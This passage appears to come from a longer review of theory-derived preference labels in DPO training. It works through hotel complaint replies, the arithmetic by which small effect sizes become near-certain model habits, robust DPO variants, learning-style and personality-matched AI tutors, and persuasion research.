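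After training on the pairs, the model followed the rule much more often but still broke it most of the time. It used more rational than emotional cues in 22.1% of its replies to mainly procedural complaints, compared with 3.6% for a version trained without the pairs and 2.0% for GPT-4.

Ordinary politeness may explain much of this. Most replies to a complaint contain an apology and some sign of respect, which already count as two emotional cues, so a reply needs three of the four rational cues to pass. In one example, a guest complained about a smell, broken air conditioning, a refused late checkout and construction noise. GPT-4 apologised and sympathised but gave no rational cues. The trained model did both, and also gave an explanation, offered to put things right and praised the hotel's suites, so it passed with three rational cues to two emotional ones.

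The trained model can invent explanations, because it has no information about the hotel beyond the guest's review. In another published example, a guest is disappointed to have no view of the lake. The model replies that the hotel makes this clear in its room descriptions and that the guest's booking agent failed to pass it on, although the review mentions no agent. A rule that favours explanations will tend to encourage such invention whenever the model has no real explanation to give. In the check for invented facts, replies to mainly procedural complaints had the most, at 0.2 per reply, though that figure rests on only ten reviews.

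Wang and Ge measured similarity to managers' replies with BERTScore, which compares two texts by the meanings of their words in context. The table shows the scores for all negative and all positive test reviews. A higher score means the reply is closer to what the manager wrote.

| Model | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.209 | 0.386 |
| Full method without the pairs | 0.172 | 0.336 |
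| Ordinary DPO on the pairs | 0.165 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4 | 0.178 | 0.285 |

The full method came closest to the managers' replies. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs scored slightly below GPT-4, so the pairs alone did not produce the improvement.

Three people who had stayed in hotels compared anonymous replies in random order. Across 200 negative reviews, they preferred the trained model's reply in 71.8% of judgments and GPT-4's in 7.2%, and the rest were ties. This gap is far too large to be luck. Across 50 positive reviews, they preferred the trained model's reply in 32.0% of judgments (48) and GPT-4's in 22.7% (34). If the raters had chosen at random whenever they did not declare a tie, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

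The raters also preferred the trained model's replies to the managers'. On positive reviews, the model won 50.0% of these comparisons and lost 38.7%, and it was clearly ahead on negative reviews as well. This is good news for a hotel that wants to use the model, but it fits poorly with the rest of the method. Wang and Ge had assumed that the managers' replies were the good ones and had counted similarity to them as a sign of quality.

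### How much of the improvement comes from the theory

The conformity figures come from a circular evaluation, one that assumes the theory it should be testing. They show that training changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction, but they would be the same even if rational replies to procedural complaints made every guest angrier.

The human judgments are only partly circular. For each negative review, the raters decided whether it contained distributive, procedural and interactional complaints, then chose the reply that better addressed each kind. They also judged overall quality. They were not told to favour rational cues, so they were free to prefer a warm reply even when the guest had complained about slow service. But the questions focused their attention on the theory's own categories, and a reply that went through the guest's problems one at a time would tend to do well.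 The raters were neither the guests who had complained nor the later guests whose ratings were the basis for the rule.

A more serious problem is that the two replies in each pair differ in much more than their cues. Hotel managers wrote all the preferred replies, and GPT-4 wrote all the rejected ones. The model could therefore learn to write like a manager and unlike GPT-4 without learning anything about fairness, and its replies would still resemble managers' replies more than GPT-4's do.

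Length also differed, so some of the 71.8% may reflect the usual human preference for long answers. The preferred replies to complaints were among the longest in the collection, while GPT-4 had instructions to write a single paragraph. Wang and Ge print three examples of replies to negative reviews, and in each the trained model's reply is longer than GPT-4's.

Wang and Ge tested how much the pairs contributed by removing them, which lowered the likeness scores. But this removes both the theory and the contrast between managers and GPT-4. A fairer comparison would keep the pairs but use placebo labels, choosing the cues in GPT-4's replies without regard to the type of complaint. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this comparison.

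The purely distributive complaints are close to a control, because they had no pairs and so the model had no rule from the theory to learn for them. If the gain came from the rules, it should be largest on complaints that had one. Yet adding the pairs improved likeness by 19% on distributive complaints, compared with 18% on mainly procedural complaints, 18% on evenly balanced ones and 28% on mainly interactional ones. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from something that carries over between types of complaint, such as the managers' style.

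The human judgments somewhat support the opposite conclusion. The model's lead over GPT-4 was larger on the three types of complaint that had pairs than on distributive complaints. Wang and Ge credit their design, including the pairs, but they also describe those three types as more complex, so the difference could come from any part of the method that helps with difficult reviews.

Wang and Ge did repeat the comparison with GPT-4 on 100 negative reviews posted after July 2024, too recent for either model to have seen in training, and their model again did better. The raters followed the same procedure as before, so the result extends to new reviews but doesn't show that guests respond better. Wang and Ge leave field experiments to future work, including tests of whether the replies affect later ratings or the number of reviews. For now, they recommend that hotels either have staff revise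 the model's drafts or use a second program to decide which reviews need a human reply. Only staff revision would give someone who knows the hotel a chance to notice an invented booking agent in a draft.

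## How a small average effect becomes a fixed habit

A weak finding can produce a model that does the same thing nearly every time, as the arithmetic connecting an effect size to a preference label shows. Suppose that, in the parcel company's choice between an explanation and an apology, explanations correlate with satisfaction at r = 0.25, the median in SCORE's original studies, or at r = 0.10, the median in its replications.

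### From a correlation to a reward gap

With two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so an r of 0.25 becomes a d of 0.52 and an r of 0.10 becomes a d of 0.20. If satisfaction follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a random customer who received an explanation is more satisfied than a random customer who received an apology is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two customers' scores has √2 times the spread of a single score. The chance is about 64% for r = 0.25 and 56% for r = 0.10, where 50% would mean no effect.

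DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns win rates into scores. Each reply has a hidden reward R, and only the difference in reward matters:

P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A win rate of 56% (55.65% before rounding) therefore implies a reward gap of ln(0.5565/0.4435), or about 0.23.

In DPO, β sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the model that best balances reward against drift multiplies the reference model's odds between two replies by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference between the replies' rewards. If the reference model is equally likely to explain or apologise, β = 0.1 gives odds of 9.7 to 1, so the trained model explains 91% of the time. With β = 1, it explains 56% of the time, the same as the win rate.

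| *r* | *d* | Win rate | Reward gap | Explains at β = 0.1 | Explains at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% | 0.11 | 76% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 56% | 0.23 | 91% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 64% | 0.59 | 99.7% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 79% | 1.34 | over 99.9% | 79% |

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as a common value of β, but some developers use lower values. *BiasScope* (2026) describes training with β = 0.01. At that value, even the gap of 0.23 would in theory lead to odds of billions to one.

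An experiment in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows the same amplification in real models. Every answer in the training set ended with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, biased towards some names, then voted on pairs of answers. On pairs that differed only in the name, answers with a name coded as black won about 67% of the time. The starting model, with half a billion parameters, used such names 52% of the time, and DPO raised this to 99%. A model with eight billion parameters reached almost the same rate.

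### Labels that allow no doubt

The calculation so far assumes labels as mixed as the customers, with 56 in every 100 favouring the explanation. A theory-derived set favours the explanation in all 100. For one pair, the DPO loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

Loss = −ln σ(βh), where h = ln(P(w)/P(l)) − ln(Q(w)/Q(l))

Here P is the new model's probability of writing a reply, Q is the reference model's, w is the preferred reply and l is the less preferred one. The quantity h measures how far training has moved the odds, on a logarithmic scale, towards the preferred reply. With mixed labels, the 44 pairs that favour the apology counteract the others, and the average loss is lowest at βh = 0.23. If the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as h grows. At β = 0.1, this loss is 0.69 when the model explains half the time, 0.59 at 91%, 0.41 at 99.9% and 0.22 at 99.9999%. At 91%,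 where the accurate, mixed labels would have ended the training, unanimous labels still push the odds 89% as strongly as they did at the start.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that if one answer always beats another, the optimal DPO model never writes the losing answer, however large β, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, is. A larger β only slows the model's approach to choosing the winning answer over the losing one 100% of the time.

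Human labels can cause the same problem. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that most data sets have only one or a few labels per pair, so each pair on its own looks unanimous. But people disagree across similar pairs, and a model that treats similar pairs alike has to compromise between their labels. Labels derived from a consistent theory all agree about the style the theory favours, so the model doesn't have to compromise on that style.

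### Recomputing the example with other losses

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a loss called IPO, which gives training a place to stop. Up to a constant factor it is

Loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ does the job of β. The loss is lowest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises again beyond it. With theory-derived labels and even starting odds, the model explains 99% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 62% of the time at τ = 1. These figures would be the same for a finding of r = 0.50 or r = 0.01, because neither the label nor τ contains any information about the effect. IPO limits how strong the habit becomes, but the developer has to decide what the evidence justifies.

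Soft labels can carry that information. In the version known as conservative DPO, each pair counts partly as marked and partly as reversed:

Loss = (1 − ε) × L(as marked) + ε × L(reversed)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. With ε = 0.44, a theory-derived label has the same effect as a 56% preference, so the model explains 91% of the time at β = 0.1 and 56% at β = 1. With ε = 0.1, it explains 90% of the time at β = 1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the win rate, and the published study probably gives one that is too high. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from a graded preference for each pair and guards against errors in the grade. It argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove this kind of uncertainty.

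Another family of methods assumes that random mistakes have reversed a known share of the labels, and tries to undo them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

Loss = [(1 − ε) × L(as marked) − ε × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The minus sign makes this very different from a soft label. Suppose 90% of customers prefer the explanation, but random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels. Then 74% of the labels favor the explanation, and the loss corrects this to (0.74 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40), or 90%. The method works well on random errors, which it was designed for. Chowdhury and colleagues used 10,000 pairs to train a model to write positive film reviews, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 for positive sentiment, soft labels 0.83 and the corrected loss 0.99, as high as DPO on clean labels.

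The same correction makes the problem worse on theory-derived labels, because it assumes that some labels in the data contradict others, and these all agree. A developer who knows that the true win rate is 56% might reason that 44% of the labels are wrong and set ε accordingly. The formula then gives a preference of (1 − 0.4435)/(1 − 0.887), or about 490%. No model can have a preference above 100%, so the loss has no minimum, and the push towards explanations starts nearly nine times as strong as in ordinary DPO and barely weakens.

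| Loss | Labels | Explains at β or τ = 0.1 | Explains at β or τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56% favour explanations | 91% | 56% |
| DPO | Theory-derived | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| IPO | 56% favour explanations | 64% | 51% |
| IPO | Theory-derived | 99% | 62% |
| Soft labels, ε = 0.44 | Theory-derived | 91% | 56% |
| Soft labels, ε = 0.10 | Theory-derived | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Flip-rate loss, ε = 0.44 | Theory-derived | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

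Fisch and colleagues offer a different remedy, which is to train a reward model on the labels and then train the language model to reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores, which are always finite. They tested this on sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. Their methods beat both DPO and IPO when the labels favoured short summaries, even though the model that judged the results was biased towards long ones. The best method in that case used several reward models, each trained on a subset with a different bias about length. A developer with theory-derived labels could not do this for the favoured style, because the data contain no pairs in which the other style wins.

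### Random flips and systematic errors

Suppose now that all customers agree which reply is better, a fifth of complaints are about rude staff, and 20% of the company's labels are wrong. If the errors are random, every type of complaint has 80 correct labels for every 20 wrong ones, so a flip-rate loss with ε = 0.2 recovers the correct preferences. If the theory is instead wrong about rude staff and right about all other complaints, the overall error rate is still 20%, but every label for complaints about rude staff is wrong. A model that can recognise these complaints learns the wrong rule for them. The flip-rate loss reinforces that rule more strongly than DPO would, because it assumes that random flips have made the labels understate the true preference, even when the labels are unanimous.

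Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge part of this. On any single wrong label, their method pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. It does better on average because fewer than half the labels are wrong and the errors are scattered. It also needs more data, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40%, that means 25 times as many pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that at 50%, the denominator of the loss is zero and the labels are pure noise.

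Newer methods try to find which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight, and lower or reverse it when the partly trained model strongly disagrees with the label. When they fine-tuned a language model on data with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, its win rate did not fall as the share of errors rose. But their guarantee holds only if a first round of ordinary DPO already points in the right direction. Reversing every label and every weight leaves their objective unchanged, so nobody can tell from the data alone which version is true.

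They also calculated that even someone who knew the true reward gap, and thought a reversal as likely as not, would have a 1/(1 + e^gap) chance of misjudging whether a single label had been reversed. For the parcel company's gap of 0.23, that is 44%. Most small effects produce close calls like this one, and those labels are the hardest to check.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) addresses errors it calls systematic, such as wrong labels that consistently favour the first answer listed. The proposed fix is to shuffle the order of the answers, which turns position bias into random noise. Shuffling doesn't remove a theory's bias, because that bias depends on the answers' content.

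Ferrara and colleagues developed a method that estimates how strongly each annotator favours a feature the developer has named, and keeps that preference out of the language model. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names. But they also prove that votes alone cannot show whether a feature makes answers better or all annotators are equally biased towards it, which is why no loss function can solve the general problem. Someone has to decide, and a developer who uses theory-derived labels has already decided that the style makes replies better. If the developer named that style as a possible bias, the estimate would have no finite value, because the theory-derived labels would favour the style every time. The method would be more useful for features that come along with the style, such as length.

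The usual tests of a reward model can also miss overconfidence, because they check only which of two answers gets the higher score. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in graded labels barely changed reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer. Accuracy on one benchmark was 0.80 when a quarter of the labels were randomly corrupted and 0.53, close to chance, when all of them were. If labels exaggerate a real difference, the order of the scores and the accuracy stay the same, but a language model trained on those scores can end up with a far stronger habit.

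### Settings in which the rule is backwards

So far, the example has assumed that the effect is d = 0.2 everywhere. Suppose instead that 0.2 is the average across many settings, such as companies, countries and kinds of parcel, and that the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The effect is then below zero in about 25% of settings, which means that apologies work better there. Their average advantage in those settings is d = 0.18, nearly as large as the overall effect in the other direction.

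This variation barely changes the overall win rate, which is 55.5% with it and 55.6% without it. A company that pooled answers from thousands of customers across every setting would get the right average, but its model would still explain about 91% of the time in the settings where explanations do harm. With theory-derived labels, the figure would be closer to 100%.

A model can learn to treat settings differently if the prompt identifies the setting and the labels change with it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes several variants of DPO for groups with different preferences, and says that ordinary DPO tends to favour the majority. Some of these variants infer the groups from patterns of disagreement among annotators when the developer doesn't know them. This is hard even when the annotators do disagree. Ferrara and colleagues tried one such method on their sixty simulated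 annotators, from three groups of twenty, and it put between 54 and 58 of them in a single group. If the labels all come from one theory, they contain no disagreement about that theory's rule, so the developer would need to know in advance where the theory fails.

### A theory with no effect behind it

If explanations made no difference, accurate labels would split evenly, the reward gap would be zero, and the model would stay where it started. But the theory-derived labels would be the same as if explanations had a large effect, so the training would be the same too. As with the hotel replies, measuring conformity to the theory would not reveal the problem.

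Customers would be no worse off if only the style of the reply changed, but explanations tend to be longer than apologies and contain more factual claims. A simplified model might have one adjustable weight for style and one for length. If the preferred reply is the longer one in 80% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%, the first training step moves the length weight 60% as far as the style weight (0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60). The model starts to write longer replies, even though length was not part of the theory.

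Real training runs show similar side effects. In examples from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two language models trained by DPO on a reward model's labels wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks. Ferrara and colleagues also used votes from 227 real annotators, who favoured long answers and Markdown formatting about equally. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer on average, an increase of 96 tokens (word fragments), but had no clear effect on how often it used Markdown. A developer therefore can't predict from the labels alone which of the accompanying features will change.

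### Where the derivation falls short

The first step is the weakest. The 56% win rate compares two different customers, each of whom saw one reply, so it is not the share of customers who would prefer the explanation if they saw both. If an explanation raises every customer's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, all of them are better off with it, and a label of 100% is correct. If it raises satisfaction by 0.9 for 30% of customers and lowers it by 0.1 for the rest, the average gain is still 0.2, but 70% are better off with the apology. We cannot distinguish these cases using only an experiment that shows each customer one reply.

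A strong habit is not always a mistake. A manager who knew only that explanations work slightly better on average, and could learn nothing more about each customer, would do best to explain every time. How strong the case is depends on how likely the finding is to be true. As a rough guess for a single business study, suppose there is a 60% chance that d is 0.2, a 30% chance that it is zero and a 10% chance that it is −0.2. The expected d is then 0.10, and switching from an even mix to constant explanations raises average satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations, or a tenth of a point on the scale used earlier. That gain is worth having if the switch has no drawbacks, but a few invented explanations could easily cancel it. A company that always explains will also have no apologies to compare with, so it will be harder to notice if the theory is wrong.

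Real models also stop well short of the theoretical optimum. Developers train for a limited time, often on a few thousand pairs, and *BiasScope* describes going through the data only once to avoid overfitting. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early partly limits the drift toward the optimum. Fisch and colleagues warn that no single stopping point suits all pairs, because pairs of similar answers go wrong sooner than pairs of very different ones. After training, Wang and Ge's hotel model followed its rule in only 22.1% of replies to mainly procedural complaints.

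Training can make the less preferred reply less likely without making the preferred one more likely. Cho and colleagues show that a model can reduce the DPO loss simply by making the less preferred reply very unlikely, and that in practice this can increase the probability of replies that appear nowhere in the data. The parcel company's model might stop apologising but explain no more often than before.

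The formula for the optimum also assumes that a model can adjust each reply independently, but in a real model, changing one reply affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three answers and a single adjustable number, where making one of the others more likely makes the best answer less likely. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the two worse answers, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 21%. With ten comparisons for each pair, it gave 48%. The number of labels of each kind can therefore matter as much as their accuracy, and a developer who generates labels by rule may produce most of them where the theory is easiest to apply.

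## Tutors matched to learning style or personality

Two studies supported Wang and Ge's rule for hotel replies, though neither measured quite what was needed to justify the rule. Some AI tutors follow a theory with much weaker support, which holds that each student has a learning style and that a tutor should identify it and teach accordingly.

### The matching claim and its test

VARK, the simplest of these theories, uses a questionnaire to find out whether a student prefers to learn by seeing, listening, reading and writing, or doing. The Felder-Silverman model places students on four scales, such as whether they favour pictures or words, or work step by step or start from the big picture. Kolb describes learning as a cycle of experience, reflection, theory and experiment, and classifies students by the parts they favour.

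People do have such preferences. The causal claim that matters for a tutor is that students learn more when the teaching matches their style than when it doesn't. This "matching hypothesis" differs from the well-supported claim that adding pictures to a text helps students in general.

To test whether students learn more when teaching matches their learning style, researchers sort students by style, randomly assign them to at least two kinds of teaching, and give everyone the same exam. According to Learning Guild's *Research Discredits Learning Styles “Matching Hypothesis”*, Pashler and colleagues argued in 2008 that the results support matching only if the method that works best for one style differs from the method that works best for another. Statisticians call this pattern a crossover interaction, and *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles* describes it as the only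 formal test of the claim.

An invented example shows why an average benefit isn't enough. Equal numbers of "visual" and "auditory" students learn about the heart from either a diagram or a recording. The table gives their average exam scores.

| | Diagram | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| "Visual" students | 75 | 65 |
| "Auditory" students | 70 | 68 |

Both groups did better with the diagram, the visual students by 10 points and the auditory students by 2, so there is no crossover, which would require each group to do better with its own format. Students whose lesson matched their style still average 71.5, compared with 67.5 for the others, because the visual students' gain of 10 and the auditory students' loss of 2 average out to a gain of 4. A teacher who gave everyone the diagram would get a higher average of 72.5.

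### What the reviews found

Pashler and colleagues found no adequate evidence for matching, and most later reviews have agreed. Hattie and O'Leary (2025) drew on 17 meta-analyses and found that studies testing matching had an average effect of d = 0.04, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). Peterson and Meissel (2015) sorted students by whether they thought in words or images and in wholes or parts. Their meta-analysis of 15 studies, described in ACU's *Learning styles*, also found effects of matching close to zero. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that grades teaching methods, found no studies rigorous enough to include when it updated its review in October 2025.

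Hattie and O'Leary found a positive average correlation of r = 0.24 (d of about 0.49) in studies that related styles to achievement without testing matching. They think these studies often confused styles with strategies. For example, a student who reports learning by writing summaries is describing a strategy, and summarising may help anyone. According to Evidence for Learning's *Learning styles*, Hattie gave the same explanation in 2009 for an average of d = 0.41 across eight meta-analyses.

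This explanation doesn't cover every positive result. McGill's *Learning Styles* (2025) contrasts Hattie and O'Leary's review, which covered 105,024 students, with another recent meta-analysis, which concluded that learning styles work. Experiments that directly compare matched with unmatched teaching also show an average benefit of about 0.32 standard deviations across 21 studies with 1,712 students. But only five of the 21 studies met a US government standard for study quality, and only 11 of the 42 outcome measures across the studies showed a crossover, in which both groups did better with their own format. If matching did nothing, chance alone would produce a crossover about a quarter of the time, or on 10 or 11 of the 42 measures.

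Students don't seem to act on their styles either. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* reports on students who took the VARK questionnaire and learned their results. Nearly 70% of them then studied in ways that didn't fit their supposed style.

### Learning styles in AI tutors

The theory remains common in education. Hattie told EducationHQ that he and O'Leary kept finding it in textbooks and on the websites of teacher education programmes, with no hint that it had been discredited. Software designers have adopted it too. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (Kucharski, Braun and colleagues, 2025) lists learning style, along with prior knowledge and interests, among the traits to which such systems adapt.

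*Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026) reviews 41 studies and matches each learning style to an AI tool. For the VARK model, an image generator draws infographics for visual learners, a language model with a synthetic voice talks to auditory learners, and read/write learners get summaries and quizzes. Kinesthetic learners, who supposedly learn by handling things, get simulations and step-by-step instructions from a language model.

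Nawarathne and colleagues mention the criticism that learning styles lack robust evidence, but in the same section they state that aligning teaching with styles improves outcomes. Their list of benefits also assumes the theory is true. For example, they say a synthetic voice supports students who process best through listening. Their best answer to the critics is that generative AI can offer the same material in several formats at once and let students choose. That design is reasonable, but it makes the style questionnaire unnecessary.

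These tables guide prompts and course design, but a developer could easily turn them into theory-derived labels by marking the spoken explanation as preferred whenever the prompt describes an auditory learner. If the true effect of matching is d = 0.04, a matched student has about a 51% chance of outscoring an unmatched one, but the developer would be marking the matched answer as preferred every time.

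### Strategies matched to personality

*PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury et al., 2026) matches teaching to personality instead. It links 17 teaching strategies to high and low scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Students high in openness get real-world examples and varied tasks, while those low in openness get direct instruction in small steps. Outgoing students get a friendly tone and role-play, and anxious students get encouragement and reassurance that mistakes are normal.

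Rooein and colleagues took these links from education research and kept the strategies a chatbot could use with one student. Much of that research is about how traits correlate with motivation, grades or a liking for online courses. Such correlations don't show that a strategy works better for one personality than for another. Working in small steps, for example, may well help careless students, but it may also help careful ones. Showing a difference would take the same crossover test that learning styles require.

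The research also covered people very different from the third-grade pupils in PATS. Several studies used university students, and one source of the advice on extraverts is a study of distance education and staff personality. The reading list even includes Massa and Mayer's work on visual and verbal learners, which, according to Learning Guild, found that students did no better with materials in their preferred format.

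PATS works through prompts and doesn't train the model. One component picks the trait to act on, chooses a strategy from the list for that trait and plans how to use it. Another writes the tutor's message. Rooein and colleagues had a language model play pupils with all 32 combinations of high and low levels of the traits, and each pupil discussed ten pictures and ten stories with the tutor. They compared PATS with a tutor that had only a simple prompt and with one that was given the pupil's personality but no list of strategies.

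Three language models judged the dialogues and favoured PATS over both alternatives. Educators recruited online also favoured PATS, but they rarely agreed with one another, and only 42% of the recruits passed the attention checks. Rooein and colleagues therefore hired four expert teachers to compare a smaller set of dialogues. The teachers also preferred PATS on motivation, empathy, engagement, initiative and suitability to the pupil's personality.

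All these judges assessed how good the teaching looked. No real students took part in the lessons, and nobody measured learning. Students were involved only at the start, when 110 at an Italian high school filled in a personality questionnaire and used an ordinary AI tutor for homework. Rooein and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to work with schools to study effects on learning.

The comparison also can't show whether the matching mattered. About 60% of the strategies PATS chose were encouragement or step-by-step help, which teachers might like for any pupil. The ordinary tutor in the Italian school had mostly just answered questions, so any teaching strategy may be an improvement. As with the hotel replies, the missing control is a placebo, here the same 17 strategies with the personalities shuffled, so that a shy pupil sometimes gets the role-play intended for an outgoing one.

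### Labels from a teaching rubric

A developer can also label the quality of the teaching instead of the student's type. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) had GPT-5 write a good reply to a wrong solution and GPT-4.1 write worse versions. Each worse version had one of five faults: it got facts wrong, missed the mistake, missed the misunderstanding behind it, gave away the final answer, or was unclear. This produced 29,390 preference pairs. The researchers read some of them and found that many of the supposedly unclear replies were harmless paraphrases, so they halved the weight of those pairs in training.

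Some items in such a rubric, like correct arithmetic, don't depend on a theory of learning, but withholding the final answer makes sense only if students learn more by working it out.

Even training on pairs labeled for accuracy may not make a model more accurate. When Petukhova and colleagues' smaller model was given only the dialogue, DPO on these pairs reduced the share of factually correct replies from 43% to 33%. When the prompt also said whether the student's solution was right, the share rose slightly, from 56% to 58%.

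Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, added an estimate of the effect on the student. For each point in a maths lesson, they collected replies from a human tutor and three language models. GPT-4o graded every reply from 1 to 10 against a rubric covering accuracy, progress and guidance. A second model, called LLMKT, predicted the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. They combined the two as

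s = λy + (1 − λ)r

where y is the predicted chance, r is the rubric grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them, normally 0.5. If two replies differed by more than 0.1 in s, the higher one became the preferred answer in a pair. If they were closer than that, Scarlatos and colleagues made no pair, which kept some of the most doubtful comparisons out of training.

In one of the paper's examples, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and a student confuses her income with her profit. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks the student to recalculate the total. The trained model asks only what half a dozen cost her: "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies got full marks on the rubric, but the predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained model's. Their combined scores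 are therefore 0.795 and 0.92, which are far enough apart to form a pair.

The example also shows a weakness of the target. A tutor can raise the chance of a correct next answer by asking an easier question, even if the student learns no more from it. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, and the rubric gives the tutor some reason not to make the steps trivial. But neither score measures whether the student could solve a similar problem alone the next day.

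On test dialogues, the average predicted chance was 0.65 for the trained model, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained model is much smaller than GPT-4o but got almost the same rubric grade, 9.37 against 9.40. However, Scarlatos and colleagues used the same two models to make the labels and to measure the results. The "student outcome" also doesn't come from real students. In the dialogues on which they tested the predictor, paid workers played the tutors and GPT-3.5 played the students, so 0.65 is one model's forecast of how another model would answer.

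Two university students also ranked the replies at 50 points by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they placed the trained model first, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (0.06 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement) or with the predictor (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

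*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor by reinforcement learning over whole conversations with a simulated student, using a reward that covered eight aspects of teaching. With training, its scores from a separate AI judge rose from 41 to 77 out of 100 for not leaking answers, and from 37 to 83 for getting students to reflect on their own thinking. In blind comparisons of dialogues, teachers also preferred it to other open tutoring systems. These results are stronger evidence that the training changed how the model teaches, but they still don't show how much students learn.

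### Studies that measured learning

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examines 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Seventy-seven assessed the quality of the teaching in some way, but only ten measured learning in real students, and only one of those ten looked at delayed retention or transfer to new material. Adak and colleagues warn against reading the others as failures, because many had different aims, such as building a better simulated student. Even among the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, however, only ten measured learning.

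The ten studies support a qualified yes to the question in the title. Several controlled studies found that AI tutoring improved learning when it had a clear teaching structure or adapted to what students needed. In a randomised trial, Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more with an AI tutor than through active learning in class. In a five-month trial in high schools, Chung and colleagues tested a system that chose the difficulty of each student's next exercise based on their work so far. These students did better on a final exam, taken without AI help, than students who got the exercises in a fixed order.

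Other results show why approval from judges isn't enough. A system called Ruffle&Riley made students more engaged, but they learned no more in the short term than students who just read the material. Long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not by itself lead students to use it for serious tutoring. The study with a delayed test found that how well students do at the time may not match how well they remember the material later, which is a problem for any target based on the student's next answer.

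Adak and colleagues don't combine the ten results into an average, because the subjects, students and comparisons differ too much.

### When a wrong match does harm

A mistaken matching rule wastes only the time spent on questionnaires and extra versions of each lesson if the formats work equally well, but if one format is better for everyone, some students get the worse one. Cuevas and Dawson (2018) found that students remembered statements far better after picturing them than after thinking about how to pronounce them, whatever their supposed style. Matching would have given the worse method to the 118 "auditory" students and the better one to only the 65 "visual" students.

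The best teaching format often depends more on the material than on the student. For example, a spoken description is a poor substitute for a map, and a diagram is a poor way to learn French pronunciation, but a tutor trained to match learning styles would sometimes choose these formats anyway. It might also give less attention to differences in what students already know, which are better documented and which Chung and colleagues' system used successfully. Some researchers also worry that children who are told they are "visual learners" will stop practising other ways of learning.

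Most of the advice in PATS is milder. Encouraging a confident pupil or giving a careful one smaller steps is unlikely to do much damage in a single lesson, and a teacher can change the prompt. The greater risk is that the tutor will misread a pupil's personality, since Rooein and colleagues intend it to infer traits from earlier chats. A pupil who gives curt answers because the exercise is too hard could look disagreeable. One of the strategies for disagreeable pupils is to communicate more efficiently, so the tutor would then leave out explanation that the pupil needed.

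## Persuasion strategies: simulated listeners and real people

Few studies of AI tutors measured learning, but researchers can measure persuasion quickly by asking people for their opinion before and after they read a message. Communication researchers have long used such measures to compare pairs of messages that make the same case in different styles, such as with and without a joke. These pairs resemble preference pairs, and there have been enough experiments to show how reliable a rule like "style A beats style B" is.

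### Thirty choices of style

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice of style. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. The average effect in a typical meta-analysis was r = 0.10, the same as the median effect in SCORE's replications. Publication bias may have inflated this figure.

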